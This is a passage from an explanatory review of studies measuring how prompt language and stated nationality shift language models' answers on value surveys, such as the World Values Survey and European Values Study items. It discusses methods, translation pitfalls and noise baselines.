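Self-consistency is the correlation between a model's scores when it repeats the same topic. It belongs in the regression because noise lowers correlations, so a model that became more consistent would seem better aligned even if its typical answer had not changed. When the researchers drew repeated samples from the human data, the scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. The models were generally less consistent, particularly outside English. Some inconsistency is unavoidable with ten imagined people, since even in a true random sample of ten from an evenly divided population, the share holding either view has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

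The second regression compares a model's alignment with US values to its alignment with "local" values, meaning those of the country or countries where the prompt language is native. A model shows US-centric bias in a language if it matches US values better than local values. For English prompts, local values are those of English-speaking countries other than the United States.

| Prompt language | Models with US-centric bias | Effect of capability, OpenAI | Effect of capability, OLMo |
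|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 1 of 9 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.44 |
| Dutch | 0 of 9 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| English | 9 of 9 | −0.24 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Portuguese | 9 of 9 | −0.30 | 0.01 (not significant) |

For Gemma, capability had a positive and significant effect on alignment with human values in all four languages. In English and Portuguese, however, OpenAI's more capable models matched human values less well. The nine models are split among three families, so each family's estimate is based on only a few models and deserves little weight. The disagreement between families still refutes the idea that better language skills reliably bring better alignment. Self-consistency had a strong effect everywhere, with coefficients between 0.405 and 0.723.

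#### Why Danish and Portuguese might differ

To explain the split in US-centric bias, Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a language written mostly in one country gives a model more uniform training text, which can counteract a pull toward American values. That may be right, but their study design leaves at least two other explanations open.

The measure puts languages with several countries at a disadvantage, because the regression compares the United States with the local countries taken together. In an invented example, a model's Portuguese answers correlate at 0.65 with Portugal, 0.45 with Brazil and 0.60 with the United States. The model is closer to Portugal than to the United States, but it counts as US-centric because the average for the two Portuguese-speaking countries is only 0.55. This cannot happen with Danish, which has only one local country.

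The other explanation is the researchers' choice of countries. Denmark and the Netherlands are rich and socially liberal, and Durmus and colleagues had found some European countries among the closest matches for a model prompted in English. A model might therefore resemble Danes more than Americans in any language. An evaluator could test this by comparing the English answers with Danish opinion as well. If those answers already match Denmark better than the United States, the Danish prompt does not explain that resemblance. This test compares answers in two prompt languages with one population, whereas the bias regression compares answers in one prompt language with two populations. Rystrøm and colleagues recommend adding Spanish, Swahili and Japanese to rule out a European bias.

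Repeated answers on the same topic agreed significantly less between languages than within one language. The researchers say this validates using language as a proxy for country, but it shows only that the prompt language affects the answers.

### What users receive

The best argument for the proxy is that it is realistic, since people seldom tell a chatbot their nationality, age or religion before asking for advice. A prompt that begins by describing an 85-year-old Danish woman is good for testing whether a model can imitate her, but hardly anyone writes such prompts. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore treat a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane and give no other clue. When a language is spoken in several countries, they deliberately leave the country unspecified to see which values the model expresses by default.

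If nine models answer Portuguese speakers in a way that fits Americans better than Brazilians and Portuguese together, people in São Paulo and Lisbon will get those answers by default, even if the models could do better when told the country. This is a good reason to test prompts that don't name a country, since an evaluation that always named one would miss the problem.

The argument supports a claim about what users of a language receive, such as "People who write to this model in Danish, and reveal nothing else, get answers that resemble Danish opinion more than American opinion." It does not support the claim that the answers express those users' values, or anyone else's. A realistic prompt is also not evidence that the model itself holds Danish values when it answers in Danish.

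A study that makes claims about users should also use them as its reference population. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so default answers to Portuguese prompts that suited people in Portugal perfectly could still fail nearly everyone who receives them. Many Danes write to chatbots in English, and a test in Danish doesn't measure the answers they get. Comparing a model's answers with those of all speakers of a language comes closer to this aim than comparing them with those of one country, although survey respondents are not a sample of chatbot users either.

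The experiment also departs from its own standard in places. Users rarely ask for an imaginary survey of ten people, and real conversations contain hints, such as place names, prices and local spelling, that a model can use. The researchers discarded replies that came back in the wrong language or without the survey format, leaving between 111 and 299 of the original 300 for each combination of model and language. They also dropped Llama and Mistral models after early trials because these either failed to follow the instructions consistently or always answered in English. These exclusions are sensible for measuring values, but a description of what Danish users encounter should include English replies to Danish questions.

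### Steering a model by language

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) treat prompt language as a way to steer a model toward a country's opinions, and report that it works better than existing methods.

Liu and colleagues kept only countries where the WVS used a single language. Where it used several, as in Singapore, the national results combine answers from people who read different questionnaires, which is a common weakness of the proxy. This left eight languages and ten countries: Argentina, Chile and Uruguay for Spanish, and one country each for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. They gave the models 144 questions in the same official translations that the human respondents had read.

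After seeing five examples of the format, the models estimated the distribution of answers, for example 31% for the first option and 4% for the second, instead of choosing one answer. Alignment was 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance. The table gives results for the two countries the paper presents in detail.

| Prompt | China, mean of eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, mean of eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
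|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Chinese or German, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, told to answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| English, told the same and shown five real distributions | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.898 |

Changing the language produced a small but useful increase in the average score in both countries. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose by 0.032, compared with a gap of 0.112 between the country it matched best, the United States, and the one it matched worst, Egypt.

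These figures give less support to the claim that using the local language beats other methods. On average, the local language alone did only as well as an English instruction to answer as a member of the country. For GPT-5, the newest model tested, it did much worse than that instruction, and in Germany it slightly lowered the score. Switching to the local language did usually help, whatever else the prompt contained, improving alignment in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and method.

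Durmus and colleagues saw no such movement in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tests. Durmus and colleagues asked which country the answers matched best, whereas Liu and colleagues asked whether the match with one country improved. A model can move toward China and still be closest to the United States. The later study also tested eight newer models and asked them to state percentages, while the earlier one used the probabilities its model assigned to each option, which were concentrated on single options. With stated percentages, shuffling the answer options barely changed the pattern of which countries each model matched best, with correlations between 0.966 and 0.997.

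Still, a better match with China doesn't show that the Chinese prompt moved the model's answers toward China in particular. If models spread their percentages more evenly in Chinese than in English, the match could also improve with Germany, Chile and Egypt, because human answers are usually spread out too. Scoring the model's answers in Chinese against the other nine countries would be a simple check. If the gain for China were no larger than the gain for the rest, the language would have made the model's answers more like people's answers in general. Liu and colleagues find that DeepSeek-R1 captures something like an average view across countries and has little sensitivity to particular ones, which is some reason to worry about this.

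Stated percentages also have the weakness of the imagined survey. A figure of 31% is the model's estimate of how many people would choose an option, and the Chinese prompt may have helped it infer whose opinions the researcher wanted. If so, the result is useful for simulating survey answers, but it's weak evidence about the values the model would show in a conversation in Chinese.

### More variation between languages than between countries

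Vicario and colleagues find, less encouragingly, that a model's moral judgments vary with the prompt language but do not preserve the differences between countries. They asked one model, GPT-4o mini, 13 questions about whether something is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The topics included tax fraud, bribery, abortion, divorce, the death penalty and political violence. They asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers.

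They then built a model score for each country from the languages in which the survey had interviewed its people:

Model score for a country = sum over languages of (share of interviews in the language × model's average answer in it)

Canada's score, for instance, is a weighted average of its English (77%) and French (23%) scores. This is fairer to countries with several languages than choosing only one. But the prompts still don't name the country the model is supposed to represent.

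The model's answers differed substantially between languages, and prompts in languages from the same family did not reliably produce similar answers. The answers matched survey results best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries were closer to other countries in the model's answers than in the survey. Among WEIRD countries, and among the others, distances tended to be slightly larger than in the survey, except between countries that share a language.

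The pattern depended on the topic. GPT-4o mini condemned bribery, tax fraud and fare dodging almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. The direction of the error outside those countries is unclear, because one passage of the paper describes the model as more restrictive than local opinion and another implies that it is more permissive. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers about it varied widely between languages. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the model interpreted the phrase differently across languages, which would make the variation a translation effect rather than a cultural one.

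These findings are compatible with successful steering by language, because Liu and colleagues measure the improvement over an English prompt, while Vicario and colleagues measure how much of the difference between countries is still missing. In an invented example, two countries' average answers to a question are 2 and 8, and a model answers 6 in English, 5.5 in the first country's language and 6.5 in the second's. Each country's language moves the model half a point closer to that country's average, which is an improvement by Liu and colleagues' standard. But the model's two answers are only 1 point apart, compared with 6 in the survey, so by Vicario and colleagues' standard most of the difference is missing.

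The other differences between the studies probably matter less, but they make the results hard to compare. Liu and colleagues used 144 questions on many subjects, eight models and ten countries with one survey language each. Vicario and colleagues used 13 moral questions, one small model from the GPT-4 generation and nearly every country in the surveys. They also asked the model for its own judgment rather than an estimate of other people's. A model may be able to estimate how opinions differ between China and Germany and still give much the same opinion in Chinese and German.

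Part of the lost diversity in the second study follows from its method. The surveys were conducted entirely in Spanish in 12 places, including Mexico, Guatemala, Chile and Uruguay. Since the model has one average answer per question in Spanish, all 12 receive the same score, and the distance between them is zero however the model answers. Seven Arabic-speaking countries also share one score, as do mainland China, Taiwan and Macao. The method also brings some WEIRD countries closer to others. For example, 86% of Kenya's score comes from the model's English answers, which puts it near the United States. Distances grew slightly among countries with different languages, which suggests that the method is not the whole explanation, but the researchers do not separate its effect from other causes.

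A better model would not fix this, because any change that brought its Spanish answers closer to opinion in Uruguay would also apply to Guatemala, where it might make the match worse.

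## One European survey asked in eight languages

An evaluator should check that a model's Spanish answers really differ from its English ones before asking which country the Spanish answers resemble. Models also change their answers when the options appear in a different order, so an apparent difference between languages can come from the order instead. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, measured the effects of both language and option order in one experiment. They didn't compare the models with any reference population, so their results don't depend on which country is chosen to represent a language.

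The researchers took their questions from the European Values Study, the sister survey of the WVS. The two organizations have collected data jointly since 2017, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page from the data archive GESIS. Human translators had already prepared the questionnaires, so they needed no machine translation. The researchers chose 172 questions about values and beliefs from the British version and looked up the same questions in Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

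The existing files paired some questions with the wrong translation or with none. Labat and colleagues accepted a translation if it appeared at least twice in the same country's files. Otherwise, they used a language model built for comparing sentences across languages to find the sentence closest in meaning. They inspected about 500 doubtful cases by hand. The resulting Multilingual European Value Survey (MEVS) has 142 questions in all eight languages.

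Each language in the MEVS comes from one country's questionnaire, and five of the 24 questions in the experiment mention the country or its people. In the English version, one asks whether employers should give priority to "British people" over immigrants, and four ask about groups living in Great Britain. The other versions presumably name their own countries or nationals, so for these five questions the country probably changed along with the language.

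### 5,760 prompts for one question

The researchers tested 32 models from the 2024 generation that anyone can download. Some were base models, which are trained only to continue text. Others were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests and give acceptable answers.

Each question offered five answers, usually from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Labat and colleagues varied three features of the prompt that don't affect the question's meaning. They put the answers in all 120 possible orders, labeled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with a colon, a space or a new line. With eight languages, this makes 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 prompts per question, or 720 in each language. They took the answer label to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of letting it write a reply. A given prompt therefore always produces the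 same answer, and all the variation comes from changes to the prompt.

The paper's simplest measure of consistency is the share of the 5,760 answers that fall on the most common option. Random choice would give 20%. The table shows the average over the ten questions that every model received.

| Model family and size (billions of parameters) | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 27.6% | 62.7% |
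| Llama 3.1, 8 | 31.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 | 38.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 | 35.7% | 42.3% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 | 30.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2, 27 | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| EuroLLM, 9 | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Instruction tuning raised consistency in every pair. Size helped less reliably. The tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did worse than a tuned three-billion-parameter Llama model (37.8%). Only seven models scored above 40%, all of them instruction-tuned, and these seven then answered 14 more questions.

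Across all 24 questions, 59% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model in the study, matched its most common answer to the question. This rises to 77% if "agree" and "agree strongly" count as the same answer, and likewise for disagreement. Random choice would give about 40% on this second measure, because two of the five options count as agreement. Nearly a quarter of the model's answers still differed from its most common one, and some of those differences are unrelated to language.

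### Format noise as a baseline

An evaluator who sees different answers in two languages needs to know how much answers vary within one language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a statement in 60% of English prompts and 52% of Portuguese ones. In both languages, listing the agreeing options first raises agreement by 10 points, and listing them last lowers it by 10. A study that happened to list them last in English and first in Portuguese would find 50% agreement in English and 62% in Portuguese, and would report the opposite language effect.

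Suppose that agreement with another statement is 85% in English and 25% in Portuguese, with the same sensitivity to order. Even the least favorable combination of formats gives 75% against 35%, a gap of 40 points. Researchers could safely report this language effect from almost any format, unlike the eight-point gap.

This standard is stricter than necessary for an experiment that uses every format equally often in each language. The effects of order then largely cancel out, so an eight-point gap could be real. But most evaluations use one or a few formats, and for them a gap smaller than the format noise is not worth interpreting. Rystrøm and colleagues instead dealt with noise by including self-consistency in their regression.

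To compare language with the features of format, Labat and colleagues calculated mutual information, the amount by which knowing one feature of the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer:

I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X)

H(R) is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how mixed they are. With answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, it is 0 bits when all answers are the same and 1.58 bits when the three are equally common. H(R | X) is the average entropy that remains once feature X, such as the language, is known. If a model agreed with every English prompt and disagreed with every Portuguese one, the entropy across both languages would be 1 bit, and knowing the language would reduce it to 0.

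For the seven most consistent models, language accounted for 0.19 to 0.35 bits of entropy on average, or about a sixth to a third of the total. The order of the answers accounted for 0.21 to 0.26 bits, and it had a larger effect than language in four of the seven models. Changing letters to numbers accounted for at most 0.02 bits, and the last character for at most 0.03.

Labat and colleagues still rank language first in all seven models, because they adjust for the number of values each feature can take. There are 120 orders but only eight languages, so each order has just 48 prompts, and chance makes small groups look more uniform than they should. Some adjustment is right, but theirs penalizes order for having many values without measuring how much of its effect is due to chance. Shuffling the labels among the prompts and recalculating would have measured that directly. The figures do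 establish that language matters far more than the trivial choice of symbols, and roughly as much as the equally trivial choice of which answer comes first.

### Unanimous on some questions, split on others

The results differ widely between questions, which the averages do not show. The table gives the average information from language across the seven models. For two of the models, it also shows in how many of the eight languages the most common answer was agree, neutral or disagree.

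| Statement | Information from language (bits) | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When jobs are scarce, men have more right to one | 0.12 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as others | 0.15 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Work should always come first | 0.39 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
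| Caring for an ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| One needs a job to develop one's talents fully | 0.56 | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |

All seven models disagreed with the statement about men's right to jobs in all eight languages. The largest language effects were on questions about work and family obligations. The five questions that name a country, or a group living in it, had an average language effect of 0.24 bits, about the same as the rest, so changing the country along with the language doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

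A large effect of language, measured in bits, can reflect a change in how consistently a model answers rather than a change of opinion. Llama's most common answer on caring for parents was agreement in every language, yet knowing the language still reduced the entropy of its answers by 0.27 bits, because it agreed more consistently in some languages than in others. Weaker competence in a language could produce that pattern if it made the order of the options affect the model's answers more. Answers can also differ between languages without being consistent within each one. On whether work should come first, Llama's answers had an entropy of 1.56 bits, and about two thirds of it remained after language was known. Labat and colleagues describe such splits as consistent within each language, which is too strong for this case.

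They suggest that the unanimous answers come from instruction tuning, since developers train models to avoid harmful content and several of the questions with unanimous answers concern discrimination or the environment. Consistent with this, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that training a model's political preferences with English data alone shifted its answers almost uniformly in five Western European languages, as Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) report in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. If the suggestion is right, a model's Czech answer on gender and jobs may reflect its developer's choices more than Czech texts, let alone the views of Czech people.

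The tuned models also show larger language effects than their base versions. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, order accounted for 0.93 bits and language for 0.015; in the tuned version, the figures were 0.20 and 0.24. The base model may already have had the differences between languages, hidden by its extreme sensitivity to order, so these figures don't show that tuning created them.

These results are limited because the researchers did not paraphrase the questions or let the models answer in their own words, and a model's most probable label doesn't always match what it would write. The models are also two years old, and GPT-5.4's nearly identical answers on the Swiss votes show that newer ones can be much more consistent. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also note that Weeber's team found negligible overall differences between languages in the six models that passed its robustness tests.

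### When the official translation asks something else

A language effect that persists across 720 formats can still come from the translation, because every format uses the same translated sentence. Human translators make gross errors less likely but don't guarantee measurement equivalence, the condition that a question measures the same thing in each language.

The German version of the WVS item on casual sex, like the Arabic, is more specific than the English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that it asks about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. A model with a single fixed opinion could accept casual sex but judge constantly changing partners more harshly, so its score would be lower in German even though its values were the same. The Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal marriage, which covers an unmarried couple who have lived together for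 ten years. Nobody would call that casual sex in English.

Answer options can fail in the same way. In the European Values Study's questions about confidence in institutions, the English "quite a lot" becomes *alguma confiança* ("some confidence") in Portuguese. Someone with moderate confidence in the church might choose that option in Portuguese but the next one down, "not very much", in English.

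Back-translation, or translating the foreign version back into the original language, exposes many such faults. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used it to show what the German and Arabic items mean. It works less well when the back-translator guesses the original wording and restores it, or when two words have the same dictionary meaning but different strength. Review by native speakers catches stiff or misleading phrasing, but it was rare in this field until recently. Among the earlier multilingual studies they discuss, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found only one in which native speakers corrected machine translations. A reviewer who reads only the Arabic version can also find it clear without noticing that its question differs from the English one. Sometimes a language has no natural phrase with the same scope as the original.

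Repairing an official translation also has a drawback. If an evaluator rewrites the Egyptian question about sex outside marriage to match the English, the language effect becomes easier to interpret, but the model no longer answers the same question as the Egyptian respondents. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn left the official wordings alone, which makes sense for a study that compares models with people. A study of language effects alone would do better with the rewritten question, or with both versions. A simple check is to translate the German question back into English and ask the model that version. If the answer moves as much as it did in German, the wording explains the gap.

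Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the role of translation on a larger scale. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. They then replaced the Spanish and French versions with machine translations of the English. This changed the wording of 55 of the 62 Spanish statements.

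Thirteen differences between languages had been robust to changes in which statements were counted. With the new translations, 12 of them kept their direction and remained robust. GPT-3.5, for instance, scored 4.8 points further right on economics in French than in English with the official translation, and 5.6 points further right with the new one. Small differences were less stable. Qwen 2.5 was slightly further left in Spanish than in French with the official translations, but about one point further right with the new ones. Before looking at any answers, the researchers had also flagged ten statements whose meaning changed between English and Spanish. Leaving these out reversed none of the robust differences.

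This is good evidence that large effects of language don't depend on one translator's choices. It can't rule out difficulties that every translator would face, since both versions were translated from the same English sentences.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not run the full test of measurement equivalence that Zavala-Rojas used on her Dutch bilinguals. The test relies on how answers vary together across many people, and repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of people. There are signs that the test would fail even within one language. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared how answers to different questions correlate in models and in humans. The distance was 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people, against 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, because the models' answers were too consistent with one another. A model can match the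 average human answer to every question even if its answers correlate in a way not found in any human population.

### The polyglot and the multitude

In the paper's title, a polyglot is a model that gives the same answer in every language, like one person who speaks several. A multitude is a model that answers as if it contained a separate speaker for each language. Labat and colleagues treat these as hypotheses about how models behave, and find that the same model can fit either one depending on the question. Other researchers treat them as ideals and disagree about which is better.

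Accountability is a strong reason to want a model that answers consistently across languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that one company serves English, Spanish and French speakers through the same product, and that most users never see what the others receive. People can't complain about a difference they don't know exists, or switch to a competitor because of it. If a model told French speakers something different about taxes or immigration, those who read only French would have no way to notice. If the answers are consistent, criticism of the English ones at least applies to those in other languages too.

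Supporters of the multitude can reply that a consistent model isn't neutral, because the single answer it gives everybody has to resemble some people's views more than others'. For example, what an adult child owes a frail parent depends partly on whether affordable nursing homes exist and on what the parent has grown up expecting. A model that applies one society's assumptions in every language will give some users advice that doesn't fit their lives, and it may slowly erode real differences between societies.

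The two ideals conflict less in conversation than in a questionnaire. In conversation, a model could explain in all eight languages that the answer depends on the care available and the parent's wishes, and then reach different conclusions for different users. If it has to choose between "agree" and "disagree", its answers can only look consistent or inconsistent across languages.

Measurement can't settle which ideal is right. Someone concerned with accountability would welcome the similarity between English and Chinese answers that worried Negru and colleagues. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn take no position on whether variation between languages is desirable. Neither pattern shows whose opinions a model resembles. A multitude may not match the opinions of any of the peoples who speak its languages, and a polyglot might match Norwegian opinion closely in all eight languages.

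The ideals also require different evidence. Researchers can check for consistency with only the model's own answers, a sound translation and a noise baseline. To check for adaptation, they need a survey of the speakers, so they must decide which speakers to count.

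## Experiments that cross prompt language with a stated country

An evaluator can specify which speakers to compare a model's answers with by naming a country in the prompt. A Spanish question that includes "I am from Mexico" has an obvious reference population. But if the English version doesn't mention Mexico, a difference between the answers could come from the language or from the mention of the country. A crossed design separates the two effects by testing every combination of language and stated country.

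In the invented example below, a model gives advice about family conflicts, and evaluators score it from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

| | English | Hindi | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country cue | 3.9 | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| "I am from India" | 3.1 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Effect of the cue | −0.8 | −0.6 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two language effects:

Interaction = (3.0 − 3.1) − (3.6 − 3.9) = +0.2

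Subtracting the cue's effect in English from its effect in Hindi gives the same 0.2. If the effects of language and cue added up, Hindi with the cue would score 3.9 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 2.8. It scores 3.0, so the two effects overlap. One explanation is that a Hindi prompt already suggests an Indian user, so the cue adds less. If that were the only reason language mattered, its effect would disappear once the user had named India. The remaining −0.1 needs another explanation, such as a faulty translation.

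A researcher who compared only the top-left and bottom-right scores would find a drop of 0.9 and might attribute all of it to Hindi, which accounts for at most 0.3.

Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the errors of four averages. If each average in the table had a standard error of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.14 for a language effect and 0.2 for the interaction, so an interaction of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

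The table also doesn't show which prompt produces answers closest to those of Indians. If Indian survey respondents averaged 3.3 on the same scale, English with the cue would come closest, and adding Hindi would make the match slightly worse by overshooting.

Many studies cover only some of the four cells. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) used country cues only in English, and warns that its results may depend on the prompt language. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* assigned the model a country's role and prompted it in that country's language, in English and in Chinese. This design can show the effect of language when a country is stated, but not the effect of stating the country. Durmus and colleagues used country cues only in English and prompted in other languages only without cues, so their results can't show whether the effect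 of a country cue depends on the prompt language.

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) varied both language and identity in an early experiment on Egypt and the United States. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, they gave four models personas in Arabic and English and compared the answers with those of Egyptian and American survey respondents. All the models matched the Americans better, and changing the language did not consistently improve the match. The personas brought the answers closer to those of people from underrepresented backgrounds. But each persona specified social class, region, sex, age, education and marital status, so the study can't show the effect of naming a country alone.

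### Ten models and eleven languages

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used much simpler cues and many more languages. They put 63 items to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country, between November 2024 and April 2025. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Every question came in four variants:

- in the local language, with no perspective specified
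- in the local language, from the perspective of "a human"
- in the local language, from the perspective of, say, "a Turkish person"
- in English, from the perspective of the same Turkish person

With twelve runs each, this produced 332,640 replies. Even the newest of these models were more than a year old when *Computational Linguistics* published *LLMs and Cultural Values* in July 2026.

The main analyses use only the last three variants. These still include plain English prompts, because the "human" prompts for the United States were in English, its local language.

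Changing the prompt language moved the answers about as much as changing the country named in the prompt. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured the spread of answers across the 11 countries as the standard deviation divided by the mean. On the WVS questions, the spread was 0.16 when only the language changed and 0.18 when only the country named in an English prompt changed. On Hofstede's questions, it was 0.21 for language and 0.15 for country.

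The two kinds of movement differed greatly in how well they matched human differences. For each question, the researchers correlated each model's answers for the 11 countries with the national averages. For each country, they also correlated the country's profile, meaning its average answers to 23 WVS questions, with the model's answers when prompted for that country. The table shows averages over the ten models.

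| Correlation with human answers | Local language, no cue | Local language, cue | English, cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's six dimensions, across countries | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 23 WVS questions, across countries | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Profile of the targeted country, across questions | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, prompting in English with an explicit perspective does best, and prompting in the local language alone does worst. All ten models showed this order on both questionnaires. A correlation across 11 countries must exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant by itself, so results for single questions deserve little weight. The agreement among the models is more convincing, although their training texts probably overlap heavily.

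Combining the cue with the local language lowered both correlations across countries compared with using the cue in English, and left the match with the targeted country's profile almost unchanged. For power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy), the correlation was 0.62 with the cue in English, 0.26 with the cue and the local language combined, and −0.04 with the local language alone.

The profiles also provide real data for repeating the arithmetic in the invented example. The figures below are correlations between the model's answers and those of people in each country.

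| Country and language | English, no cue | Local language, no cue | English, cue | Local language, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| China, Chinese | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Germany, German | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| India, Hindi | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Iran, Farsi | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
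| Japan, Japanese | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands, Dutch | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Russia, Russian | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Turkey, Turkish | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On average, switching from English to the local language raised the correlation by 0.09 without a country cue and by 0.02 with one. Adding the cue raised it by 0.17 in English and by 0.10 in the local language. The interaction is therefore about −0.07, and the local language helps mainly when nothing else in the prompt identifies the country. The 0.02 gain averages mixed results. With the cue present, switching to the local language improved the match in five countries and worsened it in the other five.

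The gain from language alone isn't specific to the country either. Without a cue, the correlation with Russian opinion was 0.23 for Russian prompts and 0.41 for Hindi prompts. Hindi prompts also matched Chinese opinion slightly better than Chinese prompts did. Only Arabic, Dutch and English prompts matched their assigned country better than prompts in every other language did. Arabic prompts even matched Indian opinion better than Hindi prompts did, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. An evaluator who had looked only at Hindi and India would have seen the correlation rise from −0.03 to 0.25 and might have concluded that Hindi brings out Indian values.

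Naming the country was more effective than changing the prompt language, but whatever the prompt, the models still mostly resembled people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Japan is in this group because its people answer these questions much like people in the other three countries. When the models were asked in English to reply as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans' answers.

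One reason a country's own language fails to strengthen the cue may be that the English prompts differ only in the nationality, whereas the local versions also differ in their translations. The narrower German question about casual sex, for instance, could shift Germany's position among the countries for a reason unrelated to Germans. Models may also follow instructions to take a perspective less closely in languages other than English. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn conclude that the variation due to language is largely unrelated to variation among humans and can obscure the variation that does match it.

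Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the local language usually helped even when the prompt also named the country. But a wider spread of estimates could have raised the models' scores without improving their rankings of countries or questions.

### Advice for people who say where they are from

Jeripity Venkata tested ten dilemmas that are closer to ordinary chatbot use than a request to answer a survey as a Turkish person. They include whether to accept an arranged marriage, leave a hated degree course that one's parents paid for, or report a relative who is harming others. Each ends with "What should I do?"

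He put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four conditions: English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". The ten countries include Nigeria, Mexico, South Korea and Germany. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

Comparing replies in the local language and in English when both prompts name the same country separates the effect of language from that of the country. The last column of the table shows the effect of language when the prompts name no country. It is given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Negative figures mean that the local language made the advice more collectivist.

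| Model | Language effect with the country stated | p-value | Language effect without a country, *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 | −0.39 (−1.13 to 0.27) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.18) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 | −0.32 (−1.00 to 0.28) |

With the country fixed, the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Without a stated country, the estimates in the last column point in the collectivist direction for all three models, and Gemini's is the largest. If these figures are right, the local language makes Gemini's advice more individualist when the country is stated and more collectivist when it isn't. The difference between the models would then be less general than the paper's abstract describes.

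The figures for prompts that name no country are much less reliable, however. Each model answered the ten English dilemmas only once for this comparison, and the paper uses these replies, which it calls the American baseline, for every country. That is legitimate, because an English prompt that names no country is the same for everybody. But the instructions to the AI judges named the user's country, so the judges scored the baseline as advice to an American and the Hindi replies as advice to an Indian. Part of the apparent language effect could therefore come from the judges. Scoring the same English replies again under each country's name would have measured that part.

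Nigeria provides such a test by accident, because its "native" prompts were in English and, without the cue, identical to the American baseline. The average score was 4.17 when the instructions described the user as Nigerian and 4.23 when they said American. The country's name doesn't seem to have swayed the judges much here, though they could react differently to other countries.

In the comparison with the country stated, ten of each model's 90 pairs are for Nigeria, and both halves of those pairs use the same language. The two halves had average scores of 3.77 and 3.78. Including these pairs doesn't create a language effect, but it probably makes the real effects look about a ninth smaller, because these pairs show almost no difference.

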